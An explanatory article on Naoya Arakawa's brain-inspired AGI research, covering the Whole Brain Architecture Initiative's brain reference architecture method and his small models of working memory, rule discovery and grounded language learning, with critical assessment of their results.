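# Naoya Arakawa on brain-inspired AGI and the whole brain architecture approach

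## Who is Naoya Arakawa, and what is the whole brain architecture approach?

Naoya Arakawa is an AI researcher in Japan who builds small computer models of human mental abilities, chiefly memory, rule discovery and language learning. He is a fellow and director of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit organisation that promotes the whole brain architecture approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems its designers did not anticipate. In this approach, engineers build machine-learning modules that represent brain regions and connect the modules the way those regions are connected in the brain. Hiroshi Yamakawa, WBAI's chair, has written most of the theory behind the approach.

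Arakawa trained as an engineer before taking a doctorate in the philosophy of language. The speaker's note for Arakawa's *Computational Implementation of Frontal Lobe Functions*, a talk to Japanese neurologists, lists a bachelor's degree in biophysical engineering from Osaka University, a master's in systems science from Tokyo Institute of Technology and the doctorate from Temple University. Arakawa spent most of their career in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, at employers such as the research institute ATR and the software company JustSystem. Language is still the goal of Arakawa's research, though much of the work toward it has been about memory and problem-solving.

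### A non-profit that supports research

WBAI came out of a burst of Japanese interest in AGI. In *Thought on Architecture* (2015) and neighbouring posts on his blog, Arakawa described how grass-roots activities turned into institutions within about a year. The media company Dwango launched an AI laboratory in November 2014, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence gave official status to a special interest group on AGI that had until then mainly surveyed articles. WBAI started in August 2015. Arakawa was loosely connected with the Dwango laboratory, where people discussed brain-mimicking AI. Yamakawa was the laboratory's director by 2017.

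WBAI's stated vision is "a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity". In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yamakawa said its mission is to promote the open development of whole brain architecture, so that human-friendly AGI becomes a public good rather than the property of whoever builds it first.

WBAI promotes research by supporting the work of others. Arakawa (2019), in *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, told a conference audience that it "basically" does not conduct R&D itself. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) lists its activities as seminars, hackathons, teaching materials, software platforms and keeping research communities in touch with one another. WBAI can offer researchers recognition and a shared plan, but it is too small to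 fund the building of a whole artificial brain. In 2019 it put up a $4,000 prize for the most biologically plausible entry in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents face tests modelled on animal cognition. The annual award that Yamakawa (2026) advertised in April, in *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, carries 50,000 yen and a certificate.

Yamakawa leads WBAI as its chair and holds research posts at several institutions. The database entry *Yamakawa Hiroshi* lists the University of Tokyo and the national research institute RIKEN among them for 2026. He also chairs the special interest group on AGI (SIG-AGI), and Arakawa is one of its secretaries, according to the programme of the group's March 2026 meeting. Arakawa's role at WBAI has been to survey and explain. After 2017 he suspended what he calls "my own research" to survey brain-mimicking AI for WBAI, and he returned to it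 only in 2020. WBAI drew up the general method, while the small models came from Arakawa's private research programme, which began three years before WBAI existed.

### Why copy the layout of the brain?

In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) argues that following the brain's layout narrows the search for a general intelligence design. A general intelligence would probably combine many computational mechanisms, and there are far too many possible combinations to try. Engineers have no unified theory for choosing among them, and an automatic search would need more computing power than anyone could secure at the time. But the brain is a working example of general intelligence, and designers who consider only systems laid out like a brain have far fewer combinations to explore.

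The approach also assumes that machine-learning modules, each with a well-defined job, can together reproduce what the brain does. Yamakawa openly presents this as a premise, and the project cannot succeed if it is false.

There is also a practical argument for the approach. The findings of neuroscience are vast, and few people both understand them thoroughly and can write the software. WBAI therefore proposes a brain reference architecture, a design document that records how brain regions connect and what each is supposed to compute, so that an engineer who knows little neuroscience can build from it. Arakawa called it a circuit diagram of the brain and a common ground for researchers who would otherwise have trouble working together. Even if the brain were a poor shortcut to AGI, a standard plan could still let separate teams build parts that fit together.

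Many AI researchers take ideas from the brain without copying its layout. Arakawa attributed this to the brain's complexity and described the choice as a trade-off between simplicity and resemblance. Arakawa also suggested, with a question mark after each claim, that a system should become more human-like the more it resembles a human brain, and that people might find a human-like system easier to understand and talk to because its constitution would be similar to theirs. Yamakawa argues more firmly that saying only that a system has something like a neocortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum constrains the design too little to recreate what those organs do.

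Whole-brain simulation is at the other extreme. It reproduces the brain's physical processes in detail, down to single neurons. Yamakawa grants that this would very likely yield human-like intelligence if neuroscientists fully understood those processes. They do not, and their instruments cannot yet record a whole brain finely enough in space and time. Even a complete recording would not show what the activity was for. Adding the chemistry inside each cell would also make the model harder to design and require much more computation.

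The whole brain architecture approach uses an intermediate level of detail. Its finest unit is a population of neurons of roughly the same type within one region. Yamakawa stops at this level because a receiving neuron identifies the type of neuron sending to it, so the population's signal has a single meaning for the receiver and can serve as one variable in a program.

The brain is proof that general intelligence is possible and that at least one design for it lies in the region where WBAI is looking, but engineers may still reach some other design first. Yamakawa concedes that machine intelligence in general need not respect biological limits, and offers a brain-like system as a milestone that AGI researchers could agree on. A wiring diagram of the brain rules out many designs, but it doesn't show what each part computes, and in 2021 neuroscientists had described the operating principles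 of only a few regions. Engineers have to guess the rest, though WBAI has a method for constraining the guesses.

Much of the approach's original appeal was the prospect of developing AGI quickly. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa put the average estimate among people involved in WBAI for the arrival of human-level AGI at 2030, and the subtitle of the 2021 paper refers to accelerating AGI's development. By May 2025, Arakawa no longer relied on this argument. In his slides for the neurologists, *Computational Implementation of Frontal Lobe Functions* (Arakawa, 2025), he asked whether neuroscience helps in developing AGI and answered, "Ten years ago we believed so." Now, amid what he called the tsunami of generative AI, "we are unsure", because present AI may reach AGI without help from neuroscience. He was still sure that neuroscience helps in developing *human-like* AI, and thought that such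 AI could help people understand humans, for instance through models of illness.

That is a considerable retreat for a director of WBAI to make in public, and it narrows the approach's purpose. If other methods reach AGI first, a brain-like design is still useful to anyone who wants a machine that thinks as people do, or who wants to know how people think. Arakawa's own research has always leaned toward these aims.

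### Intelligence beyond learned skills

Arakawa most wants to explain fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with new problems for which learned skills are not enough. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished it in 1963 from crystallized intelligence, which consists of those learned skills. Because fluid intelligence deals with new problems, it is close to the general intelligence in "AGI". Arakawa considers search its essence, because a person whose skills fail starts trying things, and trying is a kind of search.

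Arakawa uses Raven's Progressive Matrices to show what the ability needs beyond blind search. In this test, a person looks at a grid of figures with one missing and works out which figure completes the pattern. To do so, the person must find relations between figures, remember sequences, form hypotheses about the rule, and keep track of which hypotheses have failed. Most of this depends on working memory, the information someone holds for a short time while doing a task. For example, comparing two figures requires keeping the first in mind while looking at the second. This dependence is why so much of Arakawa's modelling of intelligence concerns memory.

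Arakawa uses the same distinction to criticize deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. All the skills of such a network are learned, so they are crystallized, and fluid intelligence needs some extra architecture. The older AI of hand-written programs had the opposite fault, because it searched but hardly learned. Arakawa hedges the point with the word "basically" and notes that many systems, including ChatGPT, already combine learning with search. The criticism therefore applies only to networks that do nothing but learn, and it does not show that today's AI cannot handle new problems. It does explain why he puts architecture before learning in his own work, since he thinks architecture is what lets a mind solve a task it has never seen.

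Arakawa wants the architecture to be biologically plausible. A model is plausible in this sense to the degree that it uses only mechanisms that a real brain could have. He wants it to resemble the brain in its structure, including its pattern of connections, and not only in its behaviour. His early work did not meet this standard. The agents he was building in 2015 passed information through a blackboard, a common store where every part of the program could read and write labelled entries. In *Thought on Architecture*, his answer to whether this was biologically plausible was "of course, No", since real brains are not supposed to work with a blackboard or with that kind of symbolic label.

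Arakawa treats plausibility as a matter of degree and accepts compromises. He regards huge datasets and "deep" backpropagation, the standard method of training a network by passing errors back through many layers, as implausible in a model of human learning. But he used backpropagation in a small network in 2025, noting that something more brain-like could replace it.

### From a 2012 blog to a language-learning agent

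Arakawa began his blog in 2012 with an interest in AGI and executive function, the mental control behind planning and attention. In a 2013 workshop paper, he argued that a neural network can bind information (keep together the pieces that belong to one thing) by following associative links one after another. He still thinks the brain does this. That summer he planned to test the idea with a rover that could use language, but he struggled with robot simulation and dropped it. In June 2014 he wrote a new plan, which he says "still almost holds".

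In the April 2015 version, Arakawa's aim was to address symbol grounding, the problem of connecting words to the things and events they refer to, and not only to other words. He chose verbs because sentences are built around them and because children usually begin to acquire them at around eighteen months. In the planned simulation, a learner would share a small world with agents who talked to it as parents talk to a child. The learner would repeat bits of what it heard, more or less at random, and rewards such as a smile would strengthen some of the repetitions. The program would give the learner the properties of objects and speech already separated into words, but the learner would have to form its own concepts of movement and work out which verb matched each one.

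Arakawa expected the last step to be the hardest. Several words occur together while several things are happening, so the learner must test guesses about which words refer to which things. To approach this problem, he drew on the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's idea that infants first learn to recognise their own movements and the intentions behind them, and then see other people's movements as intended too.

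His second struggle with a robot simulator ended in 2016 as the first had. It led to a smaller agent that learned to use two-word sentences with a caretaker, which he presented in 2017, before his years of surveys for WBAI. When he resumed in 2020, he worked on fluid intelligence. From 2021 he tried to build agents structured like the brain, with a loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deep structures that in his models determine whether a proposed action goes ahead. This work was his closest to WBAI's method. He gave it up in early 2024, partly because it made things too complicated.

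Arakawa had met the same difficulty with the simulators, and each time he chose something simpler. One person can get results this way, but the models that followed each deal with a single ability, so their success or failure is weak evidence of whether all the modules of a whole brain would work together. The models grew out of his 2022 conclusion that working memory and fluid intelligence both depend on remembering the order of events. Between 2023 and 2025 he built a memory for sequences and applied it to matching tasks, rule discovery and sentence parsing. At the end of 2025 he returned to grounding with a model that learns to describe moving figures on a screen, published in JSAI's *The 31st SIG-AGI* (2025), a set of reports from the Japanese AI society's group.

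Arakawa reviewed this work in *Research Plan (Review) as of 2026-01* (2026). He wrote that his aim has been to understand human cognitive functions by implementing them in a biologically plausible way, and that the overall purpose is an agent that learns language. Since nobody can build such an agent all at once, he works on one part at a time, in environments so simple that the agent doesn't need to be good at recognising patterns. The review was still the newest post on his blog in late April 2026, and he gave no talk at the special interest group's meeting that March.

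Arakawa plans to build two models next, which he expects to take a couple of years. One would infer what other agents intend, perhaps along Meltzoff's lines. The other would do what psychologists call fast mapping, in which a child learns a word after very few exposures. He suspects that the second model will need a memory for single episodes as well as the first model, because a child who hears a new word has to guess what the speaker means to point out. The 2015 plan already mentioned both inferring intentions and Meltzoff.

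## How is a map of the brain turned into working software?

In WBAI's approach, neuroscientists write a brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers build brain-like software from it. A BRA pairs a diagram of the wiring in some part of the brain with a diagram of software that could do that part's job using the same wiring. Yamakawa set out this procedure in 2021 under the name BRA-driven development.

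### From wiring to a software design

The wiring diagram follows a format called Brain Information Flow (BIF). Its nodes are circuits, and its links are bundles of axons, the fibres along which neurons send signals. A circuit can be as large as the whole visual cortex or as small as a single population of similar neurons, which WBAI calls a uniform circuit. Every link has to start from a uniform circuit. The designer also records details such as the animal species, the number of cells, whether the cells excite or inhibit their targets, and which publication reported them.

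Yamakawa takes the neocortex mainly from human data and fills in much of the rest from other primates and rodents, so no single brain has exactly this wiring. He calls the mixture "chimeric". In 2021 he could find neuron counts for every region of the mouse brain but no comprehensive counts for humans.

The software diagram, called the hypothetical component diagram, gives each circuit a function and each link a meaning. Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, which many neuroscientists think learn from reward. One part of the striatum, a structure within the basal ganglia, becomes a component that calculates the value of each action. A group of dopamine cells becomes a component that calculates the difference between expected and actual reward, and their dopamine signal becomes the number it outputs.

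The basal ganglia are an easy case because a theory of their function already existed. For regions without one, WBAI uses Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID). The designer surveys a region's anatomy, decides what the region does as a whole, and checks that some program could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. The designer then splits that function into smaller ones in as many ways as the wiring allows, and rejects any that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

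Yamakawa argues for SCID because it uses wiring data, which exist for nearly the whole brain. Experimenters usually work out what neurons do by finding activity that tracks something recognisable, such as a reward or the animal's location. That method doesn't work in most of the brain, where activity mixes too many signals.

But wiring rules out few hypotheses. WBAI's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023), revised in 2024, advises designers to pick a fairly large region, because too many hypotheses fit a small one with simple connections. It also tells them to keep every diagram that hasn't been ruled out, even when the diagrams contradict one another. If a design needs a uniform circuit that anatomists have not described, the designer may add one and label its source "makeshift". These rules are sensible for a project that can't wait for neuroscience to finish, but they make a completed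 diagram a conjecture that nobody has yet ruled out. Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa accepted this in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021), where they designed a model of the hippocampus from BRA data. They thought a candidate was worth examining if current neuroscience did not clearly rule it out.

### One dataset: the layers of the cortex

A dataset published in January 2025 shows how much the designer has to supply. The neocortex has six layers of neurons almost everywhere, in areas for sensing, movement and thought alike, so one good account of the layers might serve for all of them. Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues, in *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, collected the connections between layers from seven reviews and modelling papers. They then chose an algorithm for the layers to carry out, dynamic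 Bayesian inference, which keeps a running estimate of something hidden by combining a prediction with the latest evidence:

new estimate ∝ probability of the evidence × predicted probability

Suppose the prediction gives a cup a probability of 0.7 and a bowl 0.3, and the current image would have a probability of 0.2 if the object were a cup and 0.6 if it were a bowl. Multiplying the two probabilities for each object gives 0.14 for the cup and 0.18 for the bowl. Dividing each product by their sum gives 0.44 for the cup and 0.56 for the bowl, so the image has made the bowl more likely than the cup.

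Yamauchi and colleagues assign each quantity to a population of neurons. Layer 4 turns input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, into the probability of the evidence and passes it to layer 2. Layer 3 predicts how the hidden state will change, and one type of neuron in layer 5 combines this prediction with the previous estimate. Inhibitory neurons then scale the products so that they add up to one, and another type of neuron in layer 5 represents the new estimate. Layer 6 outputs the most probable answer.

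This design fits the anatomy, but other designs could too. Other researchers have proposed different computations for the same layers, and Yamauchi and colleagues selected the recorded connections that their algorithm needed. Connections to inhibitory neurons are under-reported because they are hard to measure. Yamauchi and colleagues also assume that the circuit has already learned how states follow one another, so the diagram explains inference but does not explain how the circuit learns. Still, the assignments are specific enough for an experimenter to test by recording from the layers, unlike a looser comparison between brains and Bayesian statistics.

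### Building, checking and merging

Yamakawa expects that machine-learning components will often behave differently from what their designers imagined, and that controlling them will get rapidly harder as their number grows. He therefore recommends that programmers start with stubs, simple components that follow hand-written rules and don't learn, and gradually replace them with components that do.

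Reviewers then check the BRA against neuroscience and the software against the BRA. Yamakawa proposes comparing the software's structure with the wiring, each component's behaviour with its assigned function, and the software's internal activity with recordings from real neurons, as well as measuring how well the whole system performs. A tester could also disable a component and see whether the system fails in the same way as a person with damage to the corresponding brain region.

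Programs built for different tasks should eventually become one system, though in 2021 this was still a plan. If two teams have each written a component for the same circuit, developers can use the common label to identify the two pieces of code to merge. They can keep the more faithful version or write one that does both jobs. Much of the case for a shared map depends on this merging, because an AGI has to use what it learned in one task to solve another.

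Arakawa has mostly contributed infrastructure to this work. He and Yamakawa presented the BIF format in a 2020 conference paper, and Yamakawa thanks him first among those who helped develop the method. In 2023 he co-authored a talk introducing the BRA Editorial System, as well as a proposal for a version of SCID organised around functions, both listed in the University of Tokyo's *Publications*. The editorial system, BRAES (2023), is a website where researchers submit BRA data for review and WBAI publishes accepted data under an open licence. Entries may contradict one another if each meets the standard, and an anatomical entry normally needs support from at least one peer-reviewed article.

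Yamakawa's plan had four milestones: a wiring diagram of nearly the whole brain, matching component diagrams, integrated software, and a search for AGI by running that software and updating it as neuroscience advances. By April 2024 WBAI had compiled wiring data for the entire brain. Its first international workshop, held online that July, drew over 100 people, according to the call for papers for the *2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). Whole-brain software has proved harder, and Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, including Arakawa, write in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* (2025) that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems".

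In May 2025, Yamakawa and colleagues presented BITS as a remedy, a framework that guides developers from design to testing and lets them build each uniform circuit from either simulated spiking neurons, for realism, or an ordinary neural network, for speed. Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) had already proposed steps toward automating the supply of anatomical data in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*. The effort continued into 2026 with public money. KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists a project led by Yamakawa, *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, that runs until March 2027. WBAI has a map of the brain and a growing collection of proposals for what its parts do, but it does not yet have the integrated software that would test them together.

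### BriCA and the hackathons

Developers need a platform to run many modules at once. Arakawa co-wrote the 2015 paper on BriCA, the Brain-inspired Computing Architecture, in which modules representing brain regions pass numerical vectors to one another. BriCA imposes some of the brain's limits on the programmer. Information travels only in the direction of the axon, so backpropagation cannot send error signals from one module back into another, and each module must learn from the signals it receives.

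BriCA also has its own clock. An observation takes several BriCA steps to pass through the modules and produce an action, while the simulated world may use different time steps. A learner can then fail to connect a reward with the action that earned it. Arakawa added a token that synchronized the modules with each cycle of observation and action.

He tried this in April 2021 on a beginner's exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Because errors could not pass between modules, he trained a perception module separately to reproduce its input, then connected it to a module that learned to move the cart. The agent learned the task but scored lower than a version that received the raw measurements directly. Arakawa attributed the lower score to information lost in the perception module. The input was only four numbers, so the module had nothing useful to compress, and separating it from the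 rest of the agent brought no benefit in this exercise.

WBAI has used hackathons since 2015 to get outsiders to build brain-inspired systems. Its 2020 event was a "modelathon" that asked for models of working memory, as Arakawa reported in *AGI in Japan, 2020* (2020). That November he argued that the next contest should use the delayed match-to-sample task, in which a sample appears and then disappears before the participant picks a matching item. The task is moderately hard and requires working memory. Engineers had no settled way to build working memory from neural networks, so the judges would also assess biological plausibility.

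WBAI ran the contest with Cerenaut, an Australian research group, and entries closed in November 2021, according to *The 5th Whole Brain Architecture Hackathon* (2020). The organisers produced a reusable test environment, sample code and a sample architecture with separate pathways for central and peripheral vision. Arakawa used the task and parts of the design in his own work, and he trained the perception module separately, following the hackathon's set-up.

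### A cortex that proposes and basal ganglia that permit

The loop from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus is repeated across most of the cortex, so a working model of it could become a standard component of larger systems. Arakawa described his version in *A Minimal Cortex-Basal Ganglia Architecture* (2021). In it, the cortex proposes an action, and the basal ganglia either allow it (Go) or block it (No-Go).

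Arakawa had an anatomical reason to divide the work this way. The human cortex has on the order of 100 million minicolumns, which are groups of about a hundred neurons each. The part of the basal ganglia that controls the thalamus has only about 100,000 neurons, or one for every thousand minicolumns. If each minicolumn can represent an action, the basal ganglia have too few of these neurons to choose among the actions, though the neurons could still release or block whatever the cortex has chosen. Arakawa (2024), in *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop*, concedes that this assumption about minicolumns is arguable.

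The test uses four cues, each made of three binary digits. For [1,1,0] and [0,0,1] the correct action is [1,0], and for [0,1,1] and [1,0,0] it is [0,1]. The correct action depends on whether the first two digits are equal, so no single digit determines it. A correct action earns a reward of 1 after a delay, a wrong one brings a penalty of 0.7, and doing nothing earns no reward.

At first the cortical module proposes actions at random. The basal ganglia module receives the cue and the proposed action, decides whether the action goes ahead, and learns from the reward. Meanwhile, a small neural network in the cortical module learns to predict the actions that went ahead. As the agent's success rate rises, the cortical module uses this network more often and proposes actions at random less often.

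Arakawa tried three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms to model the basal ganglia. With two of them, Vanilla Policy Gradient and A2C, the average reward for a Go approached the maximum of 1 after about 4,000 trials. The third, PPO, showed no apparent learning, and he did not know why. In 2023 he found that another algorithm, DQN, also worked, and he used it in the 2024 paper.

The penalty was essential because, without it, the learners always chose Go. A wrong action scored no worse than waiting, and a right one earned a reward. With the penalty, an agent that approved every random proposal would average only 0.15, since half its actions would earn 1 and half would lose 0.7. An agent can do better by refusing the wrong proposals.

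Arakawa also tried a simpler learner that just counts. If a particular combination of cue and action has received *n* Go decisions and *k* of them brought a reward, the learner estimates the chance of reward as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no experience, the estimated probability of reward is 1/2. After 7 rewards in 8 Go decisions it is 8/10, and after 8 failures in 8 it is 1/10. The learner then chooses Go with that probability, so at 8/10 it still rejects a good proposal one time in five. The estimate never reaches 1 or 0, which means the learner can still explore and make mistakes. On this task, counting improved the average reward faster than the reinforcement-learning algorithms did.

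These results show that the division of labour can work, but not that it improves learning. Arakawa also gave the task directly to the reinforcement learners, without the cortex or basal ganglia. Vanilla Policy Gradient did best, and PPO learned under some timings, though training was generally unstable. The task was also very easy. Arakawa had to limit the agent to one decision per episode to keep learning stable, and in the 2024 version he kept the reward one time step away because basic reinforcement learning failed with longer delays.

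The brain's wiring determined which modules the model has and what passes between them. Arakawa could match both inputs to the basal ganglia, the cue and the proposed action, to known connections from the cortex. The wiring determined very little about what happens inside the modules. He left out the thalamus and replaced the basal ganglia's internal circuits with an off-the-shelf algorithm, although Yamakawa's own example of a BRA breaks those circuits down into components. He split the cortex into a part that predicts, a part that mixes predictions with random guesses, and a part that selects the strongest option. He found no evidence that the brain makes this three-way division, and left the search for similar mechanisms as "homework" for neuroscience.

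### When two modules have to learn together

To test whether a component could work alongside others, Arakawa planned an agent in July 2021 for the visual match-to-sample task. The agent would move its gaze and see a single image, sharpest at the centre, instead of using the hackathon's separate pathways for central and peripheral vision. The plan also left out three cortical areas that were in the hackathon's sample architecture. He first built a version without vision, which he described in *Report on the Implementation of a Minimal Working Memory Agent* (2022).

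This agent received a short list of attributes, each encoded as binary digits, and a signal showing which attribute mattered. It had to store that attribute, wait, and then report whether a second list matched. Arakawa used two copies of his cortex and basal ganglia model, one to choose what to remember and one to choose the answer. He hoped each would help the other improve.

After 400,000 episodes the agent had not improved. The module choosing the answer had little to learn from while the memory held the wrong attribute, and the module choosing what to remember received misleading rewards because a random answer was often right by luck. Arakawa then replaced one module with a stub that always gave the correct output and trained the other, which leveled off after about 10,000 episodes. When he put the two learners back together, the reward per answer still barely passed 0.5, roughly what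 guessing between two answers would earn.

Yamakawa had recommended stubs for this kind of difficulty, but here they barely helped. The result comes from only one small agent with one choice of algorithm, and Arakawa noted that another implementation might succeed. But two modules learning together were already too many for this agent, and a whole-brain system would need far more. Arakawa concluded that the agent needed to search fewer possibilities, perhaps by remembering whole sequences of events that had led to success, and this idea led to his later models of memory.

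Arakawa made one more attempt at a larger brain-like agent in *Implementation of a Simple Visuomotor Environment and Brain-inspired Visuomotor Agent* (2024). The program looks around a screen of playing-card symbols and drags them with a cursor. It had six modules, several modelled on particular brain regions. One directed the gaze to whatever stood out, as the superior colliculus in the midbrain does, and another learned to recognise shapes. The model of the cortex and basal ganglia controlled the cursor and received a reward when its actions had surprising effects.

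The cursor module earned about three times as much reward as random movement. The shape module learned to reproduce the images, but Arakawa could not find separate internal variables for the elements in them. He had hoped such variables would make the module's output easier to interpret. He tested the modules one by one, starting nearest the visual input, and trained the cursor module before the module that predicts visual change had learned anything. The reported tests therefore did not show whether all the learning modules could improve together.

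Arakawa stopped working on such agents soon afterwards, partly because of their complexity. When he returned to eye movements in December 2025, he gave the agent shapes and colours as ready-made features, so it did not have to recognise images.

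## What do his models of rule discovery and language learning show?

After his working-memory agent failed to learn a delayed match-to-sample task in 400,000 episodes, Arakawa suspected that an agent would have less to search through if it could remember whole sequences of events. He built a model around such a memory and tested it on the same kind of task. It learned in about a hundred episodes, though what it learned was closer to a list of cases than to a rule.

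### A memory test with an unstated rule

Arakawa treats delayed match-to-sample as a first test of fluid intelligence as well as a test of memory, because participants who get no instructions must discover the rule. They have to work out that the task is about sameness, and then which attribute has to be the same. The evidence for the rule comes as a series of events. Arakawa thinks this is true even of Raven's matrices, which show all the figures at once, because a person looks at them one at a time.

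Arakawa (2024), in *A Neural Model of Rule Discovery with Relatively Short-Term Sequence Memory*, built a memory that stores a sequence after a single exposure. The model gives each moment its own cell, a stand-in for a neuron, and links the cells in a chain. Each cell has only one successor, even if the input attached to it appears in many episodes. Linking the inputs directly to each other would not work, because different things can follow the same input. For example, a red sample may come before a red target in one episode and a blue target in another.

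The state of the memory is a list of *N* digits, one for each cell, all 0 except a 1 that marks the active cell. An *N* × *N* table records which cell follows which, and two more tables connect cells with inputs. Arakawa suggests that a brain could do the same by briefly strengthening its synapses. Each cell's activity fades, and when the model needs a new cell, it overwrites the least active one.

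### One episode, step by step

In each episode, a cue indicates which of two attributes matters, then a sample appears, then a target, and finally the correct answer, "match" or "no match". The sample and target each have both attributes, but the irrelevant one keeps the same value throughout, so watching it gives no information about the answer.

The agent attends to one attribute at a time, initially chosen at random, and stores only that attribute. Attention is its only action. It predicts which answer the environment will show rather than giving an answer itself.

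Suppose the cue indicates the first attribute, and the agent happens to attend to it both times, seeing value A and then value B. As the inputs arrive, the agent recalls every successful past sequence that began the same way. It keeps them all as candidates because the first steps don't show which one will fit. If a recalled sequence ended in "no match", the agent predicts "no match". A sequence becomes a positive hypothesis if its prediction is correct and a negative hypothesis if it is wrong.

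The agent then replays the sequence in reverse and attaches a positive or negative value to each cell. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes value back from a reward over many trials. Arakawa used reverse replay to reduce the number of trials, since it assigns values to the whole sequence at once.

Recalled sequences also guide attention. If the agent attended to the first attribute in three of them and to the second in one, it now attends to the first with probability 3/4. Arakawa made the choice probabilistic because a sequence may have succeeded by luck.

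The task has two possible cues, two values of the irrelevant attribute, two of the sample and two of the target, which makes 16 settings. The agent can attend to either attribute at the sample and again at the target, which gives 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations of setting and attention. Each episode takes four cells to store, so storing every combination once would take 256.

Arakawa ran the model ten times at each of several memory sizes. After 200 episodes, agents with 500 cells predicted the answer correctly 89% of the time and agents with 100 cells 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The agents with 100 cells made no prediction in 28% of episodes and a wrong one in only 6%. When they did predict, they were right about 92% of the time, close to the 97% for agents with 500. A memory of 100 cells holds only 25 episodes, so it had probably overwritten many of the cases the agents needed.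 More memory didn't always solve the problem, and Arakawa suspects a tension between attending at random and sticking with hypotheses that have worked.

### Is this rule discovery?

An agent that always attends to the right attribute can encounter only eight sequences, one for each combination of cue, sample and target, and thirty-two cells would hold them all. The trained agent has stored these cases, but nothing in its memory represents the idea that two things are the same. If the environment introduced a third value, the agent would have to start collecting cases again, while a person who understood the task could carry on.

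Arakawa describes the model's memory as rote and acknowledges that the model does not generalize. Because it attends to one attribute at a time, it also cannot use a rule that requires two attributes together, such as "red *and* round". Its inputs are eight binary digits, and a version that worked with pictures would need image recognition.

He defended the lack of generalization on his blog, in a note also called *A Neural Model of Rule Discovery with Relatively Short-Term Sequence Memory* (2024). He wrote that most fluid intelligence tasks are one-shot and would not require generalization. This is hard to reconcile with his account of Raven's matrices, in which a person finds a rule in the complete rows and applies it to the last one. The last row is a new case, and stored copies of the other rows won't fill its gap. Arakawa added that Raven's matrices, or the similar puzzles in the ARC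 benchmark, would be a better test of general fluid intelligence. His January 2026 list of his work includes no such test.

He also holds other people's models to a standard that his own does not meet. He sets aside machine-learning solutions to visual analogy puzzles because they need many trials and so cannot discover a rule on the first try, but his own model needed about a hundred episodes on a task with 16 settings. That is still a large improvement on his earlier agent, and it supports his guess that storing whole sequences reduces the search. However, the two tasks were not identical, and the new agent had to control only its attention.

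The link to the brain is loose, as Arakawa intended. Neuroscientists have recorded reverse replay in the hippocampus, but they don't know how it would reinforce behaviour. Rule discovery seems to depend on the prefrontal cortex, and the model leaves open how the two regions would work together.

### Keeping two objects apart

Sequence memory is also relevant to an older interest of Arakawa's, the binding problem. A neural network tends to have a fixed place for each attribute, such as one group of cells for colour and another for shape. It can easily represent a red heart, but if a blue spade is also present, both colours and both shapes are active, and nothing records which colour goes with which shape. An ordinary computer program avoids the problem by storing each object in a different place.

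Arakawa's solution is to process the objects one after another. He proposed it in 2013 in a conceptual paper, "Information Binding with Dynamic Associative Representations". The 2024 model assigns different cells to objects that the agent experiences at different moments, which keeps their attributes separate. Eye movements can extend this to objects that are present together, because the agent looks at each one at a different moment.

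He needs some such mechanism for language, since a sentence like "the heart passes the diamond" is about two objects with different roles. His first working language learner avoided the difficulty by using sentences with no grammatical object. Arakawa (2017), in *Simulating the Usage Acquisition of Two-Word Sentences*, paired a learner with a single caretaker. The learner babbled, choosing words and actions from a small repertoire. The caretaker reinforced some of these choices by acknowledging them, and also reinforced some utterances by responding with the expected action.

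Arakawa chose to include "I" and "you", which are hard to learn from one person. The caretaker calls the learner "you", so a learner that only copied the caretaker would call itself "you". A child can avoid this mistake by overhearing other people talk to each other. Arakawa wanted to find out whether interaction with one caretaker could be enough, which he said earlier work had not addressed.

The learner had less to work out than in the 2015 plan. As Arakawa explained in *Research Update (2017-06)* (2017), he supplied its internal representations of actions and agents as ready-made symbols, and it learned only which words went with them. He also fixed the word order, with the subject before the verb. The agent therefore shows how social reward can attach words to concepts a learner already has, but not how the learner gets those concepts.

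Arakawa turned to grammar eight years later, in March 2025, a month before he published the test world of *A Simple Environment for Language Acquiring Agents* (2025). He used his sequence memory to build a parser, a program that finds how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Most parsers rely on a grammar that someone has written, but his starts with a sequence of word classes, such as article, noun and verb. It joins the two neighbours with the strongest statistical association, treats the pair as one item, predicts the item's class from its neighbours, and repeats. In "the dog sleeps", a name could replace "the dog", so the parser treats "the dog" as a name.

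The parser recovered the trees without error on sentences from an artificial grammar in which some constructions were set to be more common than others. When Arakawa removed those set probabilities, the parser's trees needed an average of 0.65 corrections per word, compared with 1.34 for random grouping. The method depends on uneven statistics, and Arakawa has not yet shown that natural sentences have the right kind. He also gave the parser the word classes and tested it only on simple sentences.

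### Describing what moves on a screen

*A Language Model Grounded to a Simple Visual Environment with Active Vision* (2025) describes an agent that learns to connect words to a scene. One or two figures, shaped like the suits of playing cards, move around a screen and bounce off its edges and each other. A running commentary describes them with a vocabulary of 20 words from Interlingua, a constructed international language. For instance, "Corde jalne passa Diamante" means that a yellow heart passes a diamond. The agent watches the figures, reads the commentary and learns to produce its own.

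The agent can perceive the shape and colour of only the figure it is looking at. To describe the heart passing the diamond, it must look at the heart for the subject and then at the diamond for the object. During training, its gaze shifts when a word in the commentary names a different figure from the one it is looking at. A small neural network learns from this to shift the gaze between a verb that takes an object and the name of a shape. The agent relies on that network to direct its gaze when it produces sentences by itself.

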